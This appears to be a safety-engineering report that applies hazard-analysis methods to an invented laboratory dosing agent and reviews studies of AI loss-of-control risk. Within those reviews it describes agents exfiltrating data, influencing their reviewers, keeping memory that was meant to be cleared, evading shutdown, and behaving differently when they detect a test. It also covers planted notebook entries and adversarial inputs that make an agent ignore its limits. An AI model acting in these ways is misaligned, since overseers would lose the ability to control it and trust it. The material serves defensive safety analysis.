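| The agent checks the temperature at least once a minute. If the reading is 70 °C or higher, or more than 1 minute old, it sets the pump to 0, and the pump stops within 30 seconds | Supply a false reading of 70 °C, then a frozen reading of 60 °C, and time the pump |
| The pump does not run while the sampling port is open | Open the port before and during dosing |
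| The pump does not start until the stirrer has run for 1 minute | Start a run with the stirrer off |
| No more than 200 mL goes in during one run, even if the agent restarts | Restart the agent after 150 mL and measure the total |
| Notebook text does not change the temperature limit, the readings or the approved pump rate | Plant entries that recommend each change |

The second and third constraints require signals from the port and the stirrer that the map showed were missing. The last constraint is harder to test than the others because an agent that ignores five planted entries may still follow a sixth. Software outside the model should enforce this constraint where possible.

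The first constraint leaves a margin of only 1 °C, which a small sensor error would use up. A laboratory might therefore prefer to cap the pump at 5 mL/min, where the cooling holds the reactor at 60 °C. Runs would take 40 minutes instead of 20, but neither scenario could take the reactor past 80 °C while the cooling works.

None of these constraints helps if the cooling fails, because no controller on the map has a command that would then stop the reactor from warming.

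### Applications to advanced AI

Most published attempts to apply STPA to language models concern office work and software rather than physical equipment. In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, an early proposal from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, Schulker (2024) suggested using it on a system that would answer questions about military planning orders, which can run to over 100 pages. Schulker argued that general advice on AI safety is plentiful but doesn't tell a designer what matters in a particular use, whereas working backwards from a loss does.

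In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) models an agent that helps researchers inside an AI company. The agent can read and change the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Mylius lists six losses and refers to 18 hazards, but shows four of the hazards. He then follows one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, and works through one scenario for each of four unsafe control actions.

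In one of these scenarios, staff detect an attempt to send data out but delay the shutdown because the project is urgent and the security team lacks the authority to insist. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory fails because of a software bug, and nothing checks whether it worked. In the third, an agent influences its human reviewer, and in the fourth, an agent keeps information it was supposed to lose.

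Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for the same agent. Mylius added attention to people and organisations, and he argues that the safety case would be stronger if it addressed the factors he found. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is weak evidence for STPA. He accepts that another systematic method might have found the same factors. Nobody has checked his scenarios against a working system, and he recommends a trial with a developer's own information. A good trial would also include a second team that studies the same system without STPA.

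*STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) is more general. It models a basic control loop in which people supervise a process that contains an AI. Its main product, and the new part of the work, is a table of prompts for analysts to use in the fourth step, so it has no total of hazards to compare with the other studies. The prompts cover, for example, an AI that processes information faster than its supervisors, or one so valuable that its owners come to depend on it.

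Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the table on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. They say the table is not exhaustive. They did not compare it with other methods, so nobody yet knows whether analysts find more hazards with it than without it.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) gives the fullest set of results. It models a coding agent inside a generic AI company, using documents that real companies have published. The modelled system has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. The study derives 22 unsafe control actions from six losses, eight hazards and seven commands.

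A language model then drafted about 250 scenarios for them. The team found these too detailed to work with, so a second copy of the model grouped them into general types. The text gives about 30 types, but the table lists 35. Two types closely match the dosing agent's scenarios: feedback that was accurate when the controller received it but is now out of date, and information that was correct in its original setting but doesn't apply to the current one.

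The most useful finding is that the safety team may correctly decide to shut down the agent but issue the command too late, because a warning sat in a queue or the approval procedure was slow. In the modelled company, people review a flagged session roughly 30 minutes after it ends. Testing the AI model alone would not reveal this delay, because it comes from the company's procedures.

Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods, which found a different kind of problem. One checks written plans for missing responsibilities. It showed that the published documents give someone the power to widen an AI's use early but name nobody with the power to narrow it. The other studies how ordinary variation in people's work can weaken a good design. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation instead of checking the code.

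The paper describes the 250 scenarios as "independently verified" but doesn't say who verified them or how. That check could show at most that the scenarios are plausible, because the team had no data from inside a company and did not confirm that any of the scenarios occurs in practice. The numbers therefore measure how much material the method can produce, not how many real dangers there are.

### Objections and replies

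The analysis can take a lot of effort because scenarios multiply quickly. The 22 unsafe control actions in the June 2026 study led to about 11 scenarios each, and at that rate the four in the pump table would give about 45. Mylius replies that analysts can start with the worst losses and set aside commands that can't lead to them. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

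The pilot is encouraging, but one of the two people who wrote Google's report also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and it is hard to know afterwards what an earlier analysis would have prevented. Leveson and Thomas make the stronger claim that STPA found more than older methods, at lower cost, in every comparison, but they don't give the data, and Leveson developed the method. For a small task such as dosing, the effort seems reasonable whether or not they are right, because the agent has only two commands to test.

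Two analysts may draw different maps of the same system and so find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues accept this but say that STPA at least puts the analysts' judgements on paper, where others can check them. Leveson and Thomas add that small mistakes usually don't matter. For example, an analyst who mislabels a command as feedback will skip it in the third step but will probably find the same problem in the fourth.

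That reply works for a mislabeled arrow but not for a missing one. If the analyst leaves the notebook off the dosing agent's map, the later steps are unlikely to reveal the omission. The best protection is to compare the map with the agent's actual permissions and to ask the technicians what they do during a run.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, so a laboratory that can afford only one improvement can't use it to decide which to make. Leveson and Thomas consider this an advantage, because people judge rare events badly and nobody has reliable failure rates for new software. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

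This is a good argument against false precision, but the laboratory still has to decide what to fix first. The links from each command to the losses it could cause help, because they show which scenarios could injure someone. Carlucci and colleagues chose to leave the ranking of their findings to companies with records of real incidents. The laboratory can use STPA to list the scenarios, but it needs a separate step to rate them.

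**Agents that create new commands.** The most serious objection for AI agents is that STPA tests the commands on the map, but an agent that can write and run code can take actions that no analyst listed. Barrett and colleagues leave self-modifying systems and groups of interacting agents for later work. They suggest that drawing the map could still be worthwhile because it might show that nobody could control the proposed system, which would be a reason not to build it.

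When all of an agent's actions pass through a few fixed commands, the analyst can examine those commands instead of every possible plan. A dosing agent, for example, can write any plan, but the plan can affect the reactor only by setting the pump or starting a run. The analyst can test those two commands in every dangerous context, including the contexts that earlier commands create.

The reply fails for an agent with a general tool. In the June 2026 study, "execute shell commands" counts as one command, although it lets the agent do almost anything its account on the computer allows. The matching unsafe control action, running commands beyond the assigned task, is valid but too broad to give an engineer much to test. If the laboratory let the dosing agent run its own code on the computer that controls the pump, the agent might be able to change the pump's settings or switch off the check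 on the sampling port. The table for "set pump rate" would then cover only a small part of what the agent could do, and the laboratory would have to remove that access or analyse everything the computer can reach.

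## Finding hazards by asking what could fail or deviate

STPA starts from commands. Of three older methods, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of the equipment, a Hazard and Operability study (HAZOP) starts from the steps of the process, and the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) covers the mistakes people could make at each step of a job.

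FMEA is still very common in some fields. The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that 48 of 62 published analyses used a standard form of it.

### FMEA: how each part could fail

An FMEA works from the bottom up. As *Risk-Based Fault Detection Using Bayesian Networks* describes it, the team divides the system into parts, lists how the smallest parts can fail, and traces the effects of each failure up to the whole system. The team then records causes and corrective actions, and scores each failure to decide which to fix first. The parts can also be steps of work, which is how hospitals use the method.

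The table shows one row of an FMEA for the invented dosing agent, turned on its side.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Pump command, which should set the rate to 5 mL/min |
| Failure mode | Wrong unit: the agent sends 300, meaning mL per hour, and the pump software reads it as mL per minute |
| Cause | The agent copied the rate from a procedure written in mL per hour |
| Effect on the pump | The software cuts 300 down to the maximum, so the pump runs at 10 mL/min |
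| Effect on the reactor | It warms from 60 °C by 2 °C a minute and reaches 80 °C after 10 minutes |
| Existing protection | The agent should stop the pump at 70 °C, if its readings are up to date |
| Action | Send the unit with every number, and reject any rate above 10 instead of reducing it |

The row is useful because it shows how a small mistake reaches the reactor. It also shows that cutting the rate down to 10, which looks like a safety feature, is a bad design choice because it hides the error. Rejecting the command would have exposed the error immediately.

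FMEA is good at finding single failures, such as a stuck pump, a dead sensor or a lost connection to the model. The language model is harder to put in an FMEA table. A pump fails in a handful of ways, but no team could list all the ways a model can produce a wrong answer. It is more practical to list what a wrong command could do to the pump, since the pump's rate can only be too high, too low, badly timed or missing.

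### HAZOP: how each step could depart from its design

A HAZOP team divides the process into steps and writes down the intention of each one. A facilitator then combines each intention with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to suggest deviations. For each deviation that could really happen, the team looks for causes, consequences and existing protections, and records them in a worksheet.

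Before the team can look for deviations, it has to define what the agent is meant to do. An engineer's recipe states the dosing rate, but an agent chooses the rate during the run, so "more flow" has no clear meaning until the team sets a limit. For the step "add reagent", the team could write the intention as "add 200 mL of approved reagent to the stirred reactor, between 55 and 70 °C, at no more than 5 mL/min". The agent can still plan within those limits.

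| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No reagent reaches the reactor | Blocked line | The agent raises the rate to catch up, and the line clears with the pump at 10 mL/min |
| Reverse | Liquid flows from the reactor into the reagent bottle | Pressure in the reactor while the pump is off | The reaction starts in a bottle that has no cooling |
| Late | Dosing starts after the reactor has cooled below 55 °C | An earlier run overran | Reagent collects without reacting, then reacts all at once as the reactor warms |
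| Other than | A stronger reagent goes in | Wrong bottle | Each millilitre gives off more heat than the cooling was sized for |
| As well as | Solvent goes in with the reagent | Someone rinsed the line and did not drain it | The mixture may react in a way nobody has tested |

The "reverse" row is the best argument for running a HAZOP here as well as an STPA. The analyst had listed two hazards, a reactor above 80 °C and reagent flowing while the sampling port is open. The list also needs a third, a reaction in the supply bottle. Someone doing STPA might have thought of it, but the guide word directly prompts the analyst to consider reverse flow.

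The guide words don't supply the answers, though. If nobody on the team knows that the reactor can build up pressure, they will read out "reverse", agree that the pump only pushes one way, and go on to the next word.

### SHERPA: how people could make mistakes

FMEA and HAZOP can include human errors, but they usually start from equipment and processes. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) considers which methods suit the remote control of ships, and similarly separates those designed to cover technical sources of hazard from those designed for human ones. This was a preliminary expert judgement that didn't assess how well each method covers its category.

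In SHERPA, an analyst breaks a person's job into steps. The analyst then classifies each step, for example as an action, a check or a message, and goes through a list of errors for that class. For a check, the errors include skipping it, doing only part of it, checking the wrong thing, and checking at the wrong time.

Suppose the laboratory asks the operator to approve the agent's dosing plan each morning. One step of that job is "compare the planned doses with the limits". An entry for it could look like this:

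- **Error:** The check is incomplete. The operator reads the total, which is a correct 200 mL, but overlooks a portion that the agent plans to add at 10 mL/min.
- **Consequence:** The reactor could pass 80 °C.
- **Chance to recover:** No later step in the operator's job would reveal the mistake.
- **Likelihood:** High, if plans are long and the previous hundred were fine.
- **Remedy:** Show the highest planned rate beside the limit, at the top of the screen.

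A check at the wrong time deserves its own entry. For example, the operator may properly check and approve a good plan at 9:00, but the agent may then fall behind schedule and rewrite the plan at 11:00, so it is no longer following the one the operator approved.

Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance* proposes putting the AI's steps and the person's steps in the same breakdown, so that analysts can see where one hands over to the other. Its author, Dominic Furniss, also wants analysts to find out how people really work before they design anything. In an earlier intensive care project, he found that nurses sometimes gave urgent medication without a prescription when no doctor was available. This broke hospital rules, but experienced nurses judged that waiting could be riskier. They hid the practice from managers because they expected a ban. An AI system built from the written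 rules might have blocked the medication.

The firm sells this kind of analysis, and the article doesn't report a trial of the extended method. Still, the intensive care example is a good reason to interview technicians in private, since a written procedure won't show that they wedge a door open or take samples early.

### A run in which nothing fails

In another invented run, the agent adds the reagent in portions. At 11:00 it stops the pump and waits for the reactor to cool back to 60 °C. At 11:04 a technician arrives to take a sample. The technician confirms that the pump has stopped, as the written procedure requires, and then opens the port. At 11:05 the reactor reaches 60 °C, the agent starts the next portion, and reagent splashes out of the open port.

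The pump, sensor and port all worked. The agent waited for the right temperature, and the technician followed the procedure. An FMEA of the equipment has no row for this accident because no part failed. An FMEA of the work steps might include it if the team listed sampling as a step.

In a HAZOP, the guide word "as well as" could lead someone to ask what else happens at the reactor during dosing, but only if someone in the room knows that technicians take samples mid-run. SHERPA might also miss the hazard, because the technician made no error. The analyst would have to notice that the check stays valid only until the agent's next command, which is much easier if the task breakdown includes the agent's steps.

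With STPA, analysts can find this accident more directly, because they consider when starting the pump would be dangerous even if the pump and the agent work as designed. They could also find it with any of the three older methods, but none of those methods' standard questions leads directly to it.

### What happens when two teams analyse the same work

For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran two workshops on one day at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One team of five used a healthcare version of FMEA. Another team of five, matched by profession, used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a quicker method that also relies on guide words. Both teams had the same facilitators and diagram of the service's tasks.

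The FMEA team listed 72 risks in six hours, and the SWIFT team listed 61 in two. Only 16 of the FMEA team's risks had a full match on the SWIFT list, and another 14 had a partial match. The FMEA team gave 12 of its risks the highest rating and marked them for further work, but none of those had a full match. The SWIFT team entirely missed one of the 12, the risk of staff recording the wrong dose.

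Potts and colleagues then estimated the total number of risks with a method biologists developed for counting animals. The method treats the SWIFT list as a sample of all the risks. The FMEA team had found about 37% of that sample, counting partial matches as half. If it also found about 37% of all the risks, its 72 risks imply a total of 72 ÷ 0.37, or about 195. The study's more refined formula gives 190. The two lists together contain roughly 110 different risks, so about 80 would be on neither list.

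The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that the teams miss things independently, and these two worked from the same diagram, which stopped at the edge of the service. Earlier investigations had shown that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, and both workshops largely missed these risks. The FMEA team did discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but set the issue aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples.

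Different people used each method, so the methods alone may not explain the difference in results. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares two hospital teams, 14 people in all, that both used FMEA to examine the use of the same two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17, or 34% of each list, appeared on both. That is close to the overlap in the warfarin study, even though both teams here used the same method. The numbers are small, so this is only suggestive, but who does the analysis may matter as much as which method they use.

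Shebl and colleagues also compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents that staff in the same hospital group had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type in the reports. Both teams missed this problem even though it was already in their employer's database. A HAZOP team might have caught it, since "no dose" is one of the first deviations the guide words produce. Incident reports also have gaps, so a list that matches them could still be incomplete.

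Given these results, it is hard to defend a claim that one workshop has found "all the hazards". Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods and data sources. A second team should probably also draw its own map of the work, because everyone who uses a shared map inherits its gaps.

Few organisations use more than one method. In the radiotherapy review, 49 of the 62 studies used only one. Lack of time is one likely reason. In a six-month hospital trial reported in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. Seven of the others failed because the participants had no time.

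Shorter workshops may therefore be more useful than they appear. Potts and colleagues judged SWIFT less effective than FMEA, partly on the grounds that its participants said it hadn't identified new hazards, although their table of answers shows that all five said it had. SWIFT also identified about 30 risks an hour, compared with 12 or 13 for FMEA, though the FMEA team spent some of its time on ratings. For the dosing agent, two short sessions with different people seem a better use of a day than one long session.

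Both studies were small, took place in healthcare, and did not involve AI agents. Neither included STPA, so they can't test Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more than the older methods.

### Language models that draft the analysis

A language model doesn't run out of time, so it is an obvious candidate for a second analyst. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) proposed that analysts describe a system to a model and then ask it questions, such as whether a certain failure could contribute to a certain hazard. They wanted the model to work alongside human analysts rather than replace them.

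The early results were poor. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Diemert and Weber found fewer than half of a model's outputs correct, and that a later team found about half correct. Raeisdanaei and colleagues claim much better accuracy for their own tool, which gives GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a picture of the whole control structure. But they tested it on a case from the STPA handbook, which is public, so the model may have seen the case in training.

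The test also measures the share of the model's suggestions that an engineer accepts. This is useful, but it doesn't account for hazards the model missed. A model could score 100% by suggesting ten valid hazards and still miss one that could burst the reactor.

Language models can list many hazards quickly. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The model produced 1,159 hazards from 145 losses in a few minutes, for less than two dollars, then merged them under human supervision into 50 distinct hazards. The researchers say they wouldn't have thought of some of these, such as sending walkers out in dangerous conditions. The analysis was an illustration for a position paper and had no comparison group, but it shows that somebody still has to decide which of the thousand entries are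 the same and which matter.

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, compared a model with experts. SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes the institute's tool, which restricts the model to a fixed series of tasks and supplies relevant safety knowledge as it works. The model first expands a short account of the system into a description and a set of requirements, which engineers review before the model proposes any hazards. On a small manufacturing example in which people and machines work together, the tool produced a better list of hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took less of the experts' time than a workshop. But its list was less complete than one made by experts alone.

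That result is plausible, and completeness is the right thing to measure. But the summary doesn't identify the models, and it gives no numbers, so a reader can't tell how many hazards the tool missed.

The largest test is *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers had written for real car projects. All concern one malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, in different traffic situations. Nine models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received a description of each situation and three worked examples. They had to describe the hazardous event, its physical consequence and the people at risk, and then rate the risk.

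The models nearly always identified the right people, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1. They did much worse at explaining how the event would happen in that particular situation. The best score for this was 0.200, or about 1.8 on the grader's five-point scale.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write plausible descriptions of hazards but rate risk badly. However, the models' scores suggest that the descriptions are often weak too, and that the easy task of identifying the people at risk raises the average. A language model graded each answer against a single expert answer, so it may have marked down some valid alternatives. Its scores still followed those of certified engineers fairly closely on a sample of 180 outputs.

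The risk ratings were poor. Car engineers sort hazards into classes that determine how strict the safety requirements must be. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. Two engineers who independently reviewed the reference answers agreed on about 90% of the annotations.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them more likely to make a dangerous error, classifying cases that needed special safety requirements as needing none. They did this in 14.9% of such cases with worked examples alone and in 41.0% with written reasoning. For the most serious class in the data, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Written reasoning could do further harm because a reviewer who sees several careful paragraphs above a rating may well trust it more.

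The test covered one malfunction, and the models couldn't ask questions or consult the engineers. A newer model, or one inside a workflow like Fraunhofer's, might do better. For now, a laboratory could use a model to extend a list, but people should write the list first, so that the model's choice of topics doesn't limit them, and they should do the risk ratings themselves.

### Can an agent recognise a hazard in front of it?

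Drafting an analysis comes before the work, but an agent in a laboratory may also need to notice that something is wrong during a task. LabSafety Bench, a 2024 test with 3,128 questions about laboratory safety, covers part of this ability, but it doesn't put the model in the position of a robot.

Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) tried to make *LABSHIELD* closer to real work. They photographed a workbench, a sink and a fume hood with cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists, and built 164 tasks around the pictures. Some tasks were harmless, while others required the model to stop and alert someone, or to refuse. The models answered multiple-choice questions about the scenes, and in a separate test they had to identify the dangers themselves and write a safe plan.

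| | Multiple choice (%) | Open answers, safety score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 |

Removing the answer choices lowered people's scores by about five points and GPT-5.2's by nearly 23. A multiple-choice question about an open flame beside a solvent already tells the reader about the flame. Hazard analysis consists mostly of finding such hazards, so a good multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model can do it.

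The models also misjudged the danger of tasks with moderate or high risk. GPT-5.2 judged the risk level of these tasks correctly 67.1% of the time, compared with 94.5% for people. Half of its plans passed, compared with 85.4% of the human plans.

The strongest models in this test date from late 2025, and the scores are rising. GPT-5.2 beat GPT-4o by 12 points on the open answers. However, Sun and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to generate many of the tasks, which could have made them easier or harder for that model. The test used recorded scenes, so no robot had to act on a plan.

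The dosing agent has no camera and no signal from the sampling port, so it can't recognise an open port, however well it scores or reasons about laboratory safety. A switch that cuts power to the pump when the port is open would prevent the splash at 11:05, whichever model the agent uses.

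## Rating the risk of an agent's task

The methods described so far produce a list of ways the dosing agent could overheat the reactor or splash a technician. To decide which to fix first, analysts rate each hazard by severity (how bad the resulting loss could be) and likelihood (how often they expect that loss to occur).

### Severity, likelihood and the risk matrix

A risk matrix is a table that turns the two ratings into one. The example below comes from the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), which has four severity categories. A loss is Catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. Critical losses include permanent partial disability, Marginal losses include an injury that makes someone miss a day of work, and Negligible losses are smaller still. A loss only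 has to meet one criterion, so a burst reactor that costs $50,000 to replace is still Catastrophic if it could kill the technician beside it.

| Likelihood over one system's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
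| Remote: unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard also has a level called Eliminated, for hazards that can no longer arise. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to that level, so a Catastrophic hazard stays at Medium or above as long as it exists.

The matrix is quick to use but coarse. An accident that could kill one person goes in the same column as one that could kill fifty.

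Severity is the easier rating to assign to an agent's task because it depends mostly on the equipment. Two hundred millilitres of reagent can release the same heat whether an agent, a recipe or a chemist runs the pump.

### Why likelihood is hard to state for an agent

Engineers can use the records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will stick. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can also estimate how often a whole power network will fail. They draw its generators, lines and breakers, then combine the failure rates of those parts. But a language model doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates, and its developer can change its behaviour by retraining it.

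The Department of Defense had reached a similar view of ordinary software years earlier. Its standard describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data. Software fails when it receives an input that its developers handled badly, not because it wears out like a pump, so its failure rate depends on how often that input occurs.

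The rate at which the dosing agent issues dangerous commands depends on the laboratory as much as on the model. If the agent tends to dose too fast when it is behind schedule, a manager who adds a fifth run to each day will raise that rate without changing the software.

### The risk number in FMEA

FMEA teams often rank failures by a risk priority number. They score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 each and multiply the three scores. A high detection score means people are unlikely to notice the failure in time.

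Suppose a team scores a burst reactor 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and a spoiled batch 3, 6 and 5. Multiplying the scores gives 9 × 2 × 5 = 90 and 3 × 6 × 5 = 90, so both get the same priority, even though the burst reactor could kill someone and the spoiled batch would waste a morning. If someone then adds an alarm and the team lowers the reactor's detection score to 4, its total falls to 72 and the spoiled batch gets higher priority.

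Multiplying the scores is flawed because they are only ranks. Multiplication treats a 9 as three times as bad as a 3, but the scale only shows that it is worse. The occurrence score causes further trouble here because the team knows least about it. If the burst reactor deserved a 4 for occurrence instead of a 2, its number would double to 180.

A team can avoid most of this by sorting failures by severity first and using the other scores only to order failures of similar severity. The team still has to guess how often the agent will fail.

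### Rating software by how much it controls

Under MIL-STD-882E, analysts rate software by the severity of the accident it could contribute to and by how much control it has over the equipment. They combine the two ratings into an index, which determines the "level of rigor", or how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software.

The current version of MIL-STD-882E is the 2012 standard with a change dated 27 September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a presentation by two Pentagon officials, connects the change to a policy on reducing harm to civilians. It also reports that a working group found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a revision F would need the group's recommendation and a council's approval. The tables here follow the 2012 text, so anyone whose contract requires the standard should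 check them against the change.

The categories and required tasks were not written for language models. Green (2023) noted in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* that the standard had no guidance on AI. A January 2021 draft of revision F included a separate index for AI, but its drafters hadn't finished it. Using the existing table for an agent is therefore an adaptation.

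| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls equipment, with no assured way for anything else to detect trouble and intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls equipment, but independent protections have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant protections against each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
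| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An index of 1 requires engineers to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and to test it in depth for safety. At 2 they can skip analysing the code, and at 3 they can skip the design as well. An index of 4 requires only safety tests, and 5 requires neither analysis nor safety tests.

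Three versions of the dosing agent would fit the table as follows, if a burst reactor could kill someone.

| Version | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser: displays a pump rate, which the operator enters | 3 | 2 |
| Agent with approval: sets the pump after the operator approves each command | 3 | 2 |
| Autonomous agent: sets the pump itself | 1, or 2 if an independent protection can act in time | 1 |

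The adviser belongs in the same category as the agent that needs approval, because a wrong pump rate could kill someone. Category 4 doesn't fit because it covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible consequences.

Both versions belong in category 3 only if the laboratory has redundant, independent protections and a second source of information. In the laboratory described so far, the operator learns of problems only from the agent. Without a separate temperature display and working protections, both versions move up to category 2 or 1, and their index becomes 1 in either category, even if there is a button marked "approve".

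The autonomous agent has an index of 1 even with a good independent temperature trip, a device that shuts off the pump when the reactor gets too hot. The trip lowers the risk of an accident but doesn't reduce the checking that the agent's software needs.

That checking is difficult when the software includes a language model. Engineers can read the code that connects the agent to the pump, but they can't review the model line by line, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. Under the Department of Defense's rules, a program that leaves tasks for index 1 incomplete must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The manager then either pays for the missing work or asks for formal acceptance of a High risk. An autonomous dosing agent would probably start as High for this reason alone.

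This result seems reasonable because it gives designers a reason to put the critical limit in a small conventional program that engineers can analyse completely. Also, low autonomy doesn't cancel out lethal consequences in the table, as it can in the formula in *Recursive Governance*, so an influential program with Catastrophic consequences still needs analysis as well as tests.

Green describes one attempt to replace the tasks that don't suit AI. Bruce Nagy, a Navy engineer, drew up 14 tasks that run from requirements through algorithm design to testing, with questions for developers to answer about each. Completing such tasks shows how carefully people built the software but doesn't measure how often it fails. The index also doesn't determine which protections to use. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the standard for barely defining which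 mitigations suit which level of risk, and draws on a car safety standard to address this.

### What testing can show

A laboratory that wants a failure rate can run the agent many times with water in place of reagent and count the excessive dose commands. Suppose it sees none in *n* runs. If the true chance of failure in each run is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

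(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

At 95% confidence, 299 runs without a failure support the claim that an agent fails in fewer than 1 run in 100, and about 30,000 support "fewer than 1 in 10,000". The 20 safe runs mentioned earlier support only "fewer than 14 in 100". The 95% is the chance that the test detects a failure when the agent's failure rate is exactly at the limit, so an agent that fails in 1 run in 100 would still get through 299 runs without a failure about 5% of the time.

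At 200 runs a year, 299 runs take a year and a half and 30,000 take 150 years. Testing on the real equipment can therefore show that an agent is fairly reliable, but not that it is reliable enough to be the only safeguard against a death. A simulator could do 30,000 runs much faster, but the result would depend on whether the simulator reproduces the conditions that make the agent fail.

One failure in 299 runs weakens the claim, raising the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 100. If the developers fix the fault, the count restarts from zero because the agent is a new version. Repeating the test until the agent passes doesn't support the claim, because even a bad agent will pass eventually.

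Tests that don't represent real use can understate an agent's failure rate. Suppose one real run in ten starts late, and the agent sends an excessive dose command in a fifth of the late runs. Its true failure rate is 2 in 100. If the testers start all 299 test runs on time, the agent passes every one and they report a rate below 1 in 100. Adding more runs that start on time won't correct this. The laboratory would have to test late runs separately, and the agent would have to pass 299 of them to support the same claim about late runs.

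The trials may also not be independent. If the testers run ten versions of the notebook about 30 times each, they have plenty of evidence about those ten notebooks. But for a fault that depends on the notebook's contents, the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 299, and ten trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26 in 100.

**Adversarial inputs.** The calculation also assumes that inputs in real use come from the same distribution as the test inputs, which is false when an attacker chooses them. If one notebook sentence in a million makes the agent ignore its limits, a test of 30,000 random sentences will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it in every run. The failure rate then depends on who can write to the notebook and how hard they try, which the 3/n bound does not account for.

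In red teaming, testers play the attacker. Wisakanto and colleagues note that this gives only a lower bound on what a system can do, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no attack would work. They add that some models can detect a test and adapt to it. If an agent behaves better when it detects a test, no number of test runs would be representative of its behavior in use.

### Layers of protection

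The laboratory doesn't have to get all its safety from the agent. It can add protections, test each one separately, and multiply the results. Suppose the agent makes 200 runs a year and sends an excessive dose command in 1 run in 100, or twice a year. A limiter, which caps the pump rate outside the agent's control, fails to stop such a command 1 time in 100. A temperature trip also fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the expected number of overheatings is:

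200 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year

That is one in 5,000 years. A 299-run test can check each of the three failure rates, but nobody could test the combined figure directly. Confidence in the combined figure should be lower than in each separate rate. If each rate has a 5% chance of being worse than its test suggests, the chance that at least one is worse could be as high as 15%.

The independence of the safeguards matters more than any of the numbers. Suppose the limiter lowers its cap as the reactor warms, and it reads the temperature from the same thermocouple as the trip. If that thermocouple reads low, both safeguards fail.

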